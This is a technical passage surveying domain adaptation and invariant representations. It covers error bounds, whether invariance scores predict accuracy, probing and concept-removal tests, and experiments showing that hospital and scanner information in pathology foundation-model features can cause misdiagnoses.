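*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which λ does not stay small. The input is a single number. In the source domain, it is uniform between −1 and 0, and the class is 1 above −½. In the target domain, it is uniform between 1 and 2, and the class is 1 below 1½. A classifier that predicts class 1 between −½ and 1½ is perfect in both domains, so λ is initially zero.

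Now let the feature be x + 1 in the source domain and x − 1 in the target domain. It is uniform between 0 and 1 in both, so marginal invariance holds exactly. But class 1 is now the upper half of the interval in the source domain and the lower half in the target domain. At every feature value, a classifier's prediction is wrong in exactly one domain. Its two error rates therefore sum to 1, and a classifier that is perfect in the source domain is always wrong in the target domain. The bound still holds, because λ has risen from 0 to 1.

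*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which the network only has to choose between two input variables. Both variables lie between −1 and 1, and the class is 1 when the second is positive. The two variables always have opposite signs in the source domain and the same sign in the target domain. Each variable alone is uniform in both domains and predicts the class perfectly in the source domain. In the target domain, a classifier that uses the second variable is always right, and one that uses the first is always wrong.

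Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are not enough to determine which variable to keep. As with the swapped tumour classes in an earlier section, this requires a comparison within each class, which needs target labels.

Johansson and colleagues also proved that restricting a classifier to a representation can never raise the divergence or lower λ. Discarding information can make the domains more alike, but it may also remove information needed to classify the target domain. Any resulting increase in λ can't be observed during training.

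### When class proportions differ

In both of those examples the classes are equally common in each domain. When their proportions differ, marginal invariance always causes errors.

Suppose tumours make up a share p_S of the source patches and p_T of the target patches. If a classifier labels a share q_S of the source patches as tumour, its error rate there is at least |p_S − q_S|, and the same reasoning applies to the target domain. Because the predictions depend only on the features, q_S and q_T can differ by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two feature distributions. Therefore

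ε_S + ε_T ≥ |p_S − p_T| − TV.

The hospitals in the first section have tumour shares of 50% and 90%, so under perfect marginal invariance the two error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points. A classifier with no errors must have a TV of at least 0.4, which corresponds to the 70% label-only baseline.

Zhao and colleagues proved a related bound for two classes using the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits:

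ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))².

It applies when the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. For the same two hospitals and perfectly invariant features, it gives only 7 percentage points, which is looser than the simpler bound. Zhao and colleagues also showed that their bound still holds if each domain has its own feature extractor.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from this bound that methods that learn invariant features while minimizing source error are fundamentally flawed when class proportions differ. This seems too strong for small differences. If the tumour share is 50% in one domain and 52% in the other, perfect invariance forces only 2 points of total error, and a method could easily gain more than that by removing staining effects. On Camelyon17, where the classes are balanced,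 neither bound forces any error.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of handwritten or photographed digits with different class proportions. In four transfers, target accuracy rose quickly, then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This pattern is consistent with matching the distributions eventually doing harm, but ordinary overfitting to the source domain could produce similar curves.

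### The guarantee from class-conditional invariance

Class-conditional invariance is much more strongly connected to accuracy. If tumour patches have the same feature distribution at two hospitals, any classifier built on those features detects the same share of tumours at both. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, by Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, includes a proof that if a classifier is perfect in the training domains and its features are class-conditionally invariant across the training and test domains together, it is also perfect in the test domains.

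When invariance is only approximate, a classifier's accuracy on one class can differ between two domains by at most the total variation distance between the domains' distributions for that class. If LISA's KL score of 0.134 on Waterbirds were exact, it would limit the accuracy difference between the two backgrounds to 37 percentage points, averaged over the two kinds of bird.

The guarantee covers only the domains used in the measurement. Extending it to a new domain requires class labels from that domain, and with those labels one could measure the classifier's accuracy directly.

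Invariance isn't necessary for good accuracy either. A classifier can often cope with a target domain that covers only part of the source distribution, like the hospital in the earlier example that saw only one of two kinds of tumour. It matters more whether the source data cover every region where target examples occur. Johansson and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of distributions. The source covers the whole target in the first pair but misses part of it in the second, yet the second pair is more similar as measured by maximum mean discrepancy.

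They proposed measuring only the lack of coverage. Their measure is the target's probability minus the source's in the regions where the source density is below a chosen threshold and the target density is at least as high. With a threshold of 0.2, the measure is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

### Do invariance scores predict accuracy?

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) ran the largest test of Ben-David and colleagues' theory on neural networks in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained about 12,000 networks with ERM on rotated digits, PACS and VLCS (which combines several photograph collections). For each choice of training domains, they used 100 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size. They then checked how well various measures ranked the networks by error in a new domain.

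| Measure | Rank correlation with target error |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the predictions in the target domain | 0.73 |
| Error on held-out source data | 0.71 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.28 |
| HΔH-divergence, single source | 0.15 |
| H-divergence | 0.15 |

Vedantam and colleagues chose the sign of each measure to make its correlation positive, so the table shows the strength of each relationship but not its direction. Both divergences work much like a domain probe, and both were far less informative than the error on held-out source data, which requires no data from the target domain.

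The bounds were loose mainly because the divergences were large. The λ term was small, so a single classifier on the learned features could have classified both domains accurately. Including λ in the HΔH-based bound for several source domains raised the bound's correlation with target error from 0.14 to 0.50, but computing λ requires target labels.

The divergences helped when combined with source error in a formula fitted separately for each environment. H-divergence raised the correlation slightly, from 0.71 to 0.75, and maximum mean discrepancy raised it to 0.83. A single formula for all environments did worse than source error alone, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.56. The relationship between divergence and error therefore seems to vary between environments, and someone facing a new domain has no target errors for fitting the right formula.

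All these networks used ERM and differed mainly in their training settings. The study can't show what happens when a method deliberately increases invariance. Galstyan and colleagues examined several such methods using three scores, each defined as a logistic regression's accuracy at predicting the domain minus chance accuracy:

- The first covers only the training domains. A high value suggests that the method's invariance penalty is too weak.
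- The second covers the training and unseen domains together. If only this score is high, the network has achieved invariance in training but not beyond it.
- The third repeats the second within each class. If it is high while the second is low, classes may have swapped places.

They also split the error in unseen domains into four parts. The first is the error in the training domains. The second is the additional error that remains in the unseen domains after refitting the final layer there, which indicates that the features have lost information about the class. The third arises when no single final layer suits both the training and unseen domains. The fourth is the remaining error, which comes from the particular final layer that training produced.

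The results differed sharply between datasets. On a version of Colored MNIST in which each domain has its own color for each digit, features from almost every method, including ERM, were invariant across the training domains. The unseen domain was still easy to distinguish from the training domains, and the error there was usually above 80%. Refitting the final layer on the unseen domain would have removed nearly all of that error, so the features still encoded the digit's identity.

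One method, which penalizes statistical dependence between the features and the domain, did succeed on this dataset. At a suitable penalty strength, it achieved invariance across all the domains and an error of 9%, the same as in training. A stronger penalty made the features collapse and increased the error.

On Camelyon17, Galstyan and colleagues found no correlation between the second score and the error at unseen hospitals. The largest part of the better models' error came from lost information about the class. This part tended to become erratic after the first few epochs, just as the features were becoming more invariant. The researchers then froze the features of a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained only a final layer. These features made the hospitals easy to tell apart, yet the error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for ERM trained from scratch.

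This comparison shows that a classifier can do well at a new hospital with features that reveal the hospital, but it doesn't show that the extra hospital information helped, because the frozen network also had a different architecture and had already been trained on a large photograph collection. Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link between invariance and poor features is unclear.

### Transfer without merging the domains

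In 2011, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio noticed that features that helped sentiment classifiers transfer from one kind of product review to another also made it easier to tell which kind of product a review was about. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) found something similar with images in *Connect, Not Collapse* and worked out a possible explanation.

The researchers used contrastive pretraining, which needs no class labels. It creates altered versions of each image by cropping it or changing its colors, then trains a network to give similar features to versions of the same image and dissimilar features to different images. They pretrained on unlabelled images from both domains, then trained the classifier on labelled source images. DANN also used unlabelled target images, while ERM used only source images. The table compares all three methods with the same image alterations. DomainNet figures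 are averages over 12 pairs of image styles, and Living-17 contains 17 classes of animal.

| Dataset | Domain prediction within a class: DANN | Contrastive | Target accuracy: ERM | DANN | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 86.4% | 92.5% | 37.7% | 45.8% | 44.9% |
| Living-17 | 82.0% | 87.3% | 63.3% | 71.3% | 75.1% |

The contrastive features reveal the domain more clearly than DANN's on both datasets. Their target accuracy is nearly four points higher than DANN's on Living-17 and about one point lower on DomainNet. It is well above ERM's on both.

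Shen and colleagues explain this with a toy dataset of four images: a clock and a butterfly, each as a sketch and as a photograph. Altering a clock sketch can change its domain, making it resemble a clock photograph, or its class, making it resemble a butterfly sketch. Suppose an alteration is most likely to change neither, and is less likely to change both than to change either one alone. Contrastive pretraining then puts the class along one axis of the feature space and the domain along another. A classifier trained on the sketches uses only the class axis, so it also labels the photographs correctly.

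If changing both the class and the domain is instead more likely than changing only the domain, the classes switch sides between sketches and photographs, and the same procedure mislabels every photograph. A linear probe can predict the domain perfectly in both cases, so the domain-prediction score is the same whether target accuracy is 100% or zero.

Some overlap between domains still seems to help. Pretraining only on the Living-17 images whose domain was easiest to identify gave consistently lower target accuracy than pretraining on random subsets of the same size. Images that could belong to either domain apparently help the network connect the two, even though the final features separate the domains.

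As a further check, they compared the directions that linear classifiers use in the real feature space. The directions for class and domain had a cosine similarity of only 0.01 to 0.02. This is weak evidence of a special arrangement, since two random directions in 2,048 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The similarities between directions for the same class in the source and target domains are more informative. They were 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, far higher than unrelated directions would have.

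### What happens as the penalty grows

Nguyen and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of a single invariance penalty on PACS rather than comparing training methods, which differ in many ways at once. They trained on three image styles and tested on a fourth. Earlier sections used parts of this experiment to compare the two kinds of invariance score. The full results also include accuracy in the unseen style.

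| Penalty strength | Discrepancy within classes | Domain prediction within classes | Accuracy in the unseen style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 93.4% | 89.2 ± 0.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.026 | 92.5% | 89.2 ± 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 89.5% | 91.7 ± 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 80.1% | 89.2 ± 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.021 | 75.5% | 84.1 ± 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 34.6% | 16.1 ± 2.8% |

Accuracy in the unseen style peaks at a mild penalty and then falls as the penalty increases, even though both invariance scores keep improving. At the peak, a probe could still identify the style of nearly 90% of images. Networks with domain-prediction accuracies of 93.4%, 92.5% and 80.1% all had the same accuracy in the unseen style.

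At the strongest penalty, the classifier's accuracy is close to chance for seven classes. The features have probably collapsed, but confirming this would require the accuracy in the training styles, which the results don't include. The benefit of the mild penalty is also less certain than it looks in the table, because it comes from one choice of styles, and picking the best of six settings by target accuracy favours lucky results.

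Nguyen and colleagues argue that requiring invariance across more domains makes the problem worse. Suppose color is a reliable clue to the class in photographs and paintings but is missing from pencil sketches. Features invariant across photographs and paintings can include color, but adding sketches rules it out. Each new domain adds conditions and removes none, so under exact class-conditional invariance, adding domains never increases how much information about the class the features can retain.

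This argument concerns the information that remains, which is not the same as accuracy in a new domain. Adding domains can also eliminate misleading clues. The experiment on rotated, colored digits shows both effects. It used a fixed total number of training images and CORAL, which matches the covariance of the features across domains. As on Colored MNIST, flipped labels limited accuracy to about 75%.

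| Training domains | Weakest penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| 9 | 72.0% | 64.9% |
| 11 | 70.4% | 67.7% |
| 17 | 69.4% | 59.8% |

With three domains, the classifiers were barely better than chance, so the first additional domains helped a lot. Accuracy later fell from its peak by 2.6 points with the weakest penalty and by 7.9 points with the strongest. Having fewer images from each domain could explain part of the decline, but not why it was larger with a stronger penalty. CORAL matches features pooled across classes rather than within each class, so the experiment is only a loose test of the theoretical argument.

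Broader benchmarks also offer little evidence that more invariance is better. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight specialized methods under identical conditions and found that none clearly beat it. In a more recent comparison on four datasets by Nguyen and colleagues, ERM averaged 59.8%, ahead of CORAL at 58.1%, DANN and IRM at 52.2% each, and a method that matches features using maximum mean discrepancy at 51.1%. Three methods using the same network did better than ERM, at 60.4%, 60.8% and 61.9%. They learn from several expert networks, constrain the training gradients or control the shape of the loss, rather than matching features across domains.

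### Domain information that helps

Some features vary between domains and are still useful in new ones. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues discussed this in 2023 with photographs from wildlife cameras, where each camera is a domain. The background includes details specific to one camera, such as a particular rock, but it also shows the habitat, and the habitat affects which species are likely to appear. They randomized the camera-specific details while preserving the habitat.

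Ignoring domain information can lower accuracy in new domains. Suppose two species look identical in night photographs, and half the cameras are in woodland and half in grassland. In woodland, 90% of the animals belong to the first species, and in grassland 90% belong to the second. A classifier that uses the habitat is right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for one that ignores it. The same is true at new cameras if the pattern holds there.

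Using habitat breaks both marginal and class-conditional invariance, because animals of the same species have different backgrounds at different cameras. It still satisfies the IRM condition, because a given habitat implies the same odds of each species at every camera. Using habitat would worsen the classifier's score on a domain probe, just as recognizing the rock would.

Sometimes the best prediction for the same input depends on the domain. *Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs* (2025) argues that most of the benchmarks on which ERM is hard to beat lack this kind of shift. When the shift is present, the paper finds that adding domain-specific information to the features, instead of removing it, gives better results than ordinary ERM on the pooled data.

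### Accuracy figures to report with an invariance score

The constant network from the first section gives the same output for every patch, so it scores perfectly on both measures. Its domain-prediction accuracy is no higher than that of always predicting the largest domain, and its exact KL divergence is zero.

Partial collapse is harder to notice. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on balanced classes, and we replace its output with two equal logits for a random half of the patches, breaking the tie with a coin toss. Its accuracy falls to 72.5%, and the KL divergence between any two hospitals within each class is exactly halved, although the remaining outputs are no more alike than before.

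If a method has a lower invariance score than ERM but is also less accurate on held-out examples from the training domains, part of its advantage may come from discarding information about the class. This comparison requires reporting that accuracy for both the method and ERM. Accuracy for each class is better than a single average, because a classifier can ignore a rare class with little effect on the average.

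Good results in the training domains don't guarantee good results in other domains. If a new hospital's scanner adds a tint that never appeared in training, scores from the training hospitals can't show how the network will respond. A claim about new domains therefore needs accuracy measured on domains absent from training, reported for each domain with the variation across repeated training runs. The researcher should choose the penalty strength and other settings without using those domains' labels. In the PACS experiment, the wrong penalty would turn a gain of 2.5 points into a loss of 73.

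Worst-group accuracy is also necessary when classes are unevenly spread across domains, as in Waterbirds. If accuracy in a new domain is poor, refitting the final layer on some labelled examples from that domain and testing it on others can help explain why. A large improvement means the features still contain the class information and the original final layer used it badly. Little improvement suggests that the information is missing or that a linear layer can't extract it.

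## Whether the classifier uses the domain information a probe finds

A probe can find domain information in a network's features even if the final layer gives that information no weight. To test whether the classifier uses it, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the information from the features or by scanning the same tissue on another machine. Experiments on pathology models show that stored hospital information can cause wrong diagnoses, especially when the hospital correlates with the diagnosis in the training data.

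### A domain label that the final layer ignores

In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis starts from a trained classifier with features h and logits z = Wh + b. Suppose we attach the domain label q to the features, with one extra entry per domain that is 1 for the true domain and 0 otherwise, and give these entries zero weight in the final layer:

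h′ = (h, q), z′ = Wh + 0·q + b = z.

The predictions, accuracy and loss stay the same on any dataset, but a linear probe on h′ can now identify the domain perfectly.

Two networks can therefore make the same predictions on every input even if only one of them has invariant features, so no measurement of their predictions, including accuracy in new domains, can distinguish them. Sevetlidis proves that a property of the features can be inferred from the predictions only if every network under consideration that makes those predictions has that property. This can happen if the final layer never maps two different feature vectors to the same output. Then, if changing the stain doesn't change the outputs, it doesn't change the features either. A final layer that reduces 1,024 features to two logits will rarely meet this condition.

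The same construction shows that a feature probe's accuracy does not measure whether the classifier uses the hospital label. Suppose a different final layer on h′ adds 3 to the tumour logit whenever q indicates hospital B. This classifier uses the hospital label and the original does not, but the probe's accuracy is 100% for both because they have the same features.

Sevetlidis applied the construction to PACS and OfficeHome, another image collection with four domains. The classifiers were ResNet-18 networks, and the label increased the number of features from 512 to 516. The table gives averages over three training runs.

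| Dataset | Class accuracy, with or without the label | Domain prediction without the label | Domain prediction with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.2% | 94.9% | 100% |
| OfficeHome | 75.6% | 66.7% | 100% |

The last column follows from the construction, so the experiment illustrates the argument but does not test it. The domain label comes from the dataset's records, but a separate network could supply the extra entries by predicting the domain from the pixels, though it might make some errors.

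### Similar accuracy with different features

Ordinary training can also produce networks with similar accuracy but different amounts of domain information. Sevetlidis trained Waterbirds classifiers with ERM and four other methods, tuning each of the four to bring its validation accuracy and loss close to ERM's. Two restrict how much information the features can carry. A third penalizes changes in the features when the image is altered, and the fourth, supervised contrastive training, pulls together the features of images from the same class. The values are means and standard deviations over ten runs.

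| Method | Test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Background prediction (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.7 ± 1.4% | 59.0 ± 11.7% | 88.7 ± 0.5% |
| Deterministic bottleneck | 88.3 ± 1.2% | 55.2 ± 8.4% | 82.1 ± 2.7% |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8 ± 1.0% | 54.5 ± 7.8% | 85.5 ± 1.2% |
| Penalty on image alterations | 89.0 ± 1.3% | 63.1 ± 11.9% | 89.3 ± 0.5% |
| Supervised contrastive | 88.8 ± 1.8% | 60.0 ± 7.6% | 89.3 ± 0.6% |

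Average test accuracy varies by 1.3 percentage points, but background prediction varies by 7.2. The two bottleneck methods have the least background information in their features and also the lowest worst-group accuracy. If less background information meant less reliance on the background, we would expect the opposite. But worst-group accuracy varies so much between runs that the order of the methods could be partly due to chance.

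The absolute probe scores are hard to interpret because the paper does not specify which images the probes used. Predicting the domain from the class alone gives a balanced accuracy of 50% on the test images but 91.8% on the training images, which is higher than any score in the table.

### What a measurement at the logits adds

The final layer discards the appended label, so a probe on the logits would give the same result with or without it. The logits cannot contain more domain information than the features, so any domain information a probe finds in the logits has passed through the final layer. Logit measurements such as IP_adp and IP_kl therefore come closer than feature probes to testing whether the classifier uses domain information.

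They still don't show that the domain changes any decision. A shared shift in the logits or a difference in confidence can reveal which hospital an image came from while leaving almost every diagnosis the same. The difference between hospitals may also be medically real. If one hospital sees larger tumours, a classifier that ignores staining could reasonably be more confident there.

A classifier can use the domain even when its logits have the same distribution in each domain. Suppose some property t of the tissue follows N(0, 1) among the tumour patches at both hospitals, and the margin for these patches is 2 + t at A but 2 − t at B because the staining differs. Both margins follow N(2, 1), so the KL divergence is zero and no within-class probe can beat chance. The classifier misses 2.3% of the tumour patches at each hospital, those with t below −2 at A and those with t above 2 at B. It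 would therefore classify about 4.6% of tumour patches differently if the other hospital had prepared the slide.

### Removing the domain from the features

A more direct test is to remove the domain information from the features and check whether the classifier's predictions change. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) developed this kind of test for language models.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the domain from the features.
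2. Remove the part of each feature vector that lies along the probe's weights. For two domains and a weight vector w of length 1, this gives h′ = h − (w · h)w.
3. Train a new probe on the altered features and repeat until the probe is at most one percentage point better than always naming the most common domain.
4. Pass the altered features through the original final layer and compare the predictions with the original ones.

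With a linear final layer, each removal changes the logits by −(w · h)Ww. If Ww is zero, as it is for the entries of the appended label, the predictions don't change.

Removing anything from the features may lower accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second control, they gave the removed property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the final layer. If accuracy doesn't recover, the removal has destroyed other information too.

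They applied the test to BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words from context, and removed information about grammatical properties instead of domains. The table gives results for three of the six properties, from tests in which the input included the word BERT had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing random directions |
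|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |

The probe identified phrase starts far better than the 59% majority baseline, but removing this information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy by 32 points, and restoring it raised accuracy to 97.3%, so most of the loss came from the missing property. Across all six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only about 0.09.

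The effect of removing information about phrase starts depends on the task. When the word was hidden from BERT, as in its training, removing this information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%.

Elazar and colleagues also computed the KL divergence between the model's predicted probabilities before and after removal. Removing part-of-speech information gave a divergence of 3.21, removing the same number of random directions gave 0.36, and removing phrase-start information gave 0.01. This divergence compares two outputs for the same example, so it measures the effect of the removal, whereas IP_kl measures a difference between groups.

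*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) has since applied the idea to images. Its method erases concepts from an image's features, passes the result to the classifier's final layers and checks whether the prediction changes.

### When removal also damages class information

Removing domain information may also damage class information that correlates with it, so a changed prediction does not prove that the classifier used the domain. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that removal can cause this damage even when the classifier never used the removed information.

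For instance, let feature c be positive for tumour and negative for healthy tissue, let feature s measure the staining, and suppose the classifier uses only the sign of c. If tumours are more common at the hospital with darker stains, a probe for the hospital may learn the weights (0.6, 0.8) for c and s. Removing that direction replaces c with

c′ = 0.64c − 0.48s.

A tumour patch with c = 1 and s = 2 now has c′ = −0.32, so the classifier labels it healthy. With s = −2, c′ would be 1.6 and the classifier would still label it a tumour. The removal has made the classifier depend on staining, and a researcher who saw the changed predictions would wrongly conclude that it had depended on staining from the start.

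A probe may use c even if s alone identifies the hospital perfectly. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe trained to separate the groups by the widest possible margin will use the class feature if that feature helps separate the examples closest to the boundary. They also showed that repeated removal can destroy all the information in the features. In their experiments on text, the damage grew with the correlation between the class and the removed property, until the classifier was no better than random guessing.

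The problem would be severe on Waterbirds. A feature that is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, whatever the background, averages 0.70 on water and −0.97 on land in the training set, so a method that equalizes the means would treat it as background information. Giving every combination of bird and background equal weight makes both averages zero, so the method would leave the feature alone. But with only 56 waterbirds on land, estimates of the real features' averages would be noisy.

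More precise removal methods also help. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original procedure with LEACE and with mean projection, which removes the directions along which the group averages differ. In two of three cases, the original procedure reduced accuracy less than removing random directions did, so it provided no evidence that the model used the property. This did not happen with LEACE or mean projection, and accuracy recovered better when the researchers gave the property back to the model.

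Unchanged predictions after linear removal also don't prove that the classifier ignores domain information. Linear removal makes the domains' average features equal, but the spread of the features can still differ between domains, and the final layer may respond to that difference.

### Changing the domain and keeping the content

Another approach is to change the domain of the input. If a laboratory scans one piece of tissue on two machines, the biology is the same in both images, so any difference in the classifier's predictions must come from the scanning. The researcher runs many such pairs through the classifier and counts how often the prediction changes. Scanning some slides twice on the same machine would show how many changes to expect from random variation.

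*SCORPION* (2025) provides data for this test from 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines. The resulting 2,400 patches are aligned, so each set of five shows the same cells. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used another multi-scanner dataset and found that large pretrained pathology models are still affected by the choice of scanner. It proposes an extra training loss that reduced this effect when predicting a lung-cancer mutation from slides, without lowering accuracy.

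Rescanning doesn't change how a hospital cuts or stains its tissue. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* simulates different stains instead. It tests 306 classifiers that predict a genetic feature of tumours, using the same images under four simulated staining conditions. The classifiers' AUROC on the original images ranged from 0.769 to 0.911 and was only weakly correlated with their robustness to staining (r = −0.28). AUROC on the original images is a poor guide to how a classifier responds to a new stain, at least if the simulated stains are realistic.

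Paired images would reveal the problem in the earlier example with margins of 2 + t and 2 − t, which neither IP_adp nor IP_kl can detect. They also avoid the side effects of removing features. However, they show only that the classifier responds to the change, not whether it does so through the directions a probe found.

### Hospital information and errors in pathology models

Some of the clearest evidence that stored domain information can do harm comes from pathology. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen used 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Logistic regression on features from the model Phikon-v2 predicted the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. For Virchow2, the figures were 95.7% and 78.6%.

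To find out whether this affected diagnoses, they classified each patch by a vote among the most similar patches in the training data. When the vote was wrong, they checked which centres the patches that voted for the wrong cancer came from. They limited this analysis to the two cancers with data from all five centres, so if the centre had no effect, 20% of these patches should have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This can't be because they came from the same slide as the misclassified patch, since all patches from a slide have the same cancer type.

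The evidence for logistic regression is weaker. Logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify the patches that the voting method often misclassified because of their centre, but some patches may simply be hard for both methods.

They also proposed a robustness index, which takes each patch's 50 nearest neighbours and divides the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. The index was 0.74 for Phikon-v2 and 1.2 for Virchow2, the only model above 1.

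Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested whether classifiers use hospital information by varying the correlation between hospital and diagnosis. They trained linear tumour classifiers on features from nine pretrained models, using patches from two Dutch hospitals. Each training set contained 15,000 tumour and 15,000 normal patches, but the share of tumour patches ranged from 50% at both hospitals to 100% at the first and 0% at the second. The test set always had the opposite extreme, with tumour patches only from the second hospital and normal patches only from the first.

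With balanced training data, accuracy was above 90%. With the most extreme training set, it fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The pretrained features were the same throughout, so the difference came from how the new classifiers used them. In the most extreme case, the training data gave the classifiers no way to distinguish the effect of the hospital from the effect of the tumour. But accuracy had already fallen considerably when the shares were 83% and 17%, even though a sixth of the training patches contradicted the association.

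The amount of hospital information a model encoded did not determine the harm to the classifier. Newer models such as UNI and Virchow generally encoded the hospital more strongly than older ones, but classifiers built on them were slightly more robust to moderate correlations. Normalizing the stain colours improved accuracy with the unbalanced training sets, but not to the level reached with balanced ones.

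Members of both teams later developed PathoROB, a benchmark with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, and published it in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, the features of 20 models predicted the hospital with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that the models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Combining stain normalization with a statistical correction of the features did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

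De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove hospital information after training without introducing bias, because hospitals see different patients and the directions that encode the hospital probably overlap with those that encode biology. More recent results are somewhat encouraging. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, used adversarial training to make the hospital much harder to predict without changing the pretrained model, and disease classification stayed as accurate or improved. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) raised the PathoROB index of every model it tested by 0.048 to 0.366, with scores tending towards about 0.9. The share of neighbours with the same biological class changed comparatively little.

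The harm also depends on the task. In *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* (2026), when the centre or scanner changed, ten pretrained models remained accurate at deciding whether a slide contained tumour. The same kinds of change clearly reduced accuracy at identifying the tissue type in individual patches, with the largest losses for Phikon-v2 and Hibou-L.
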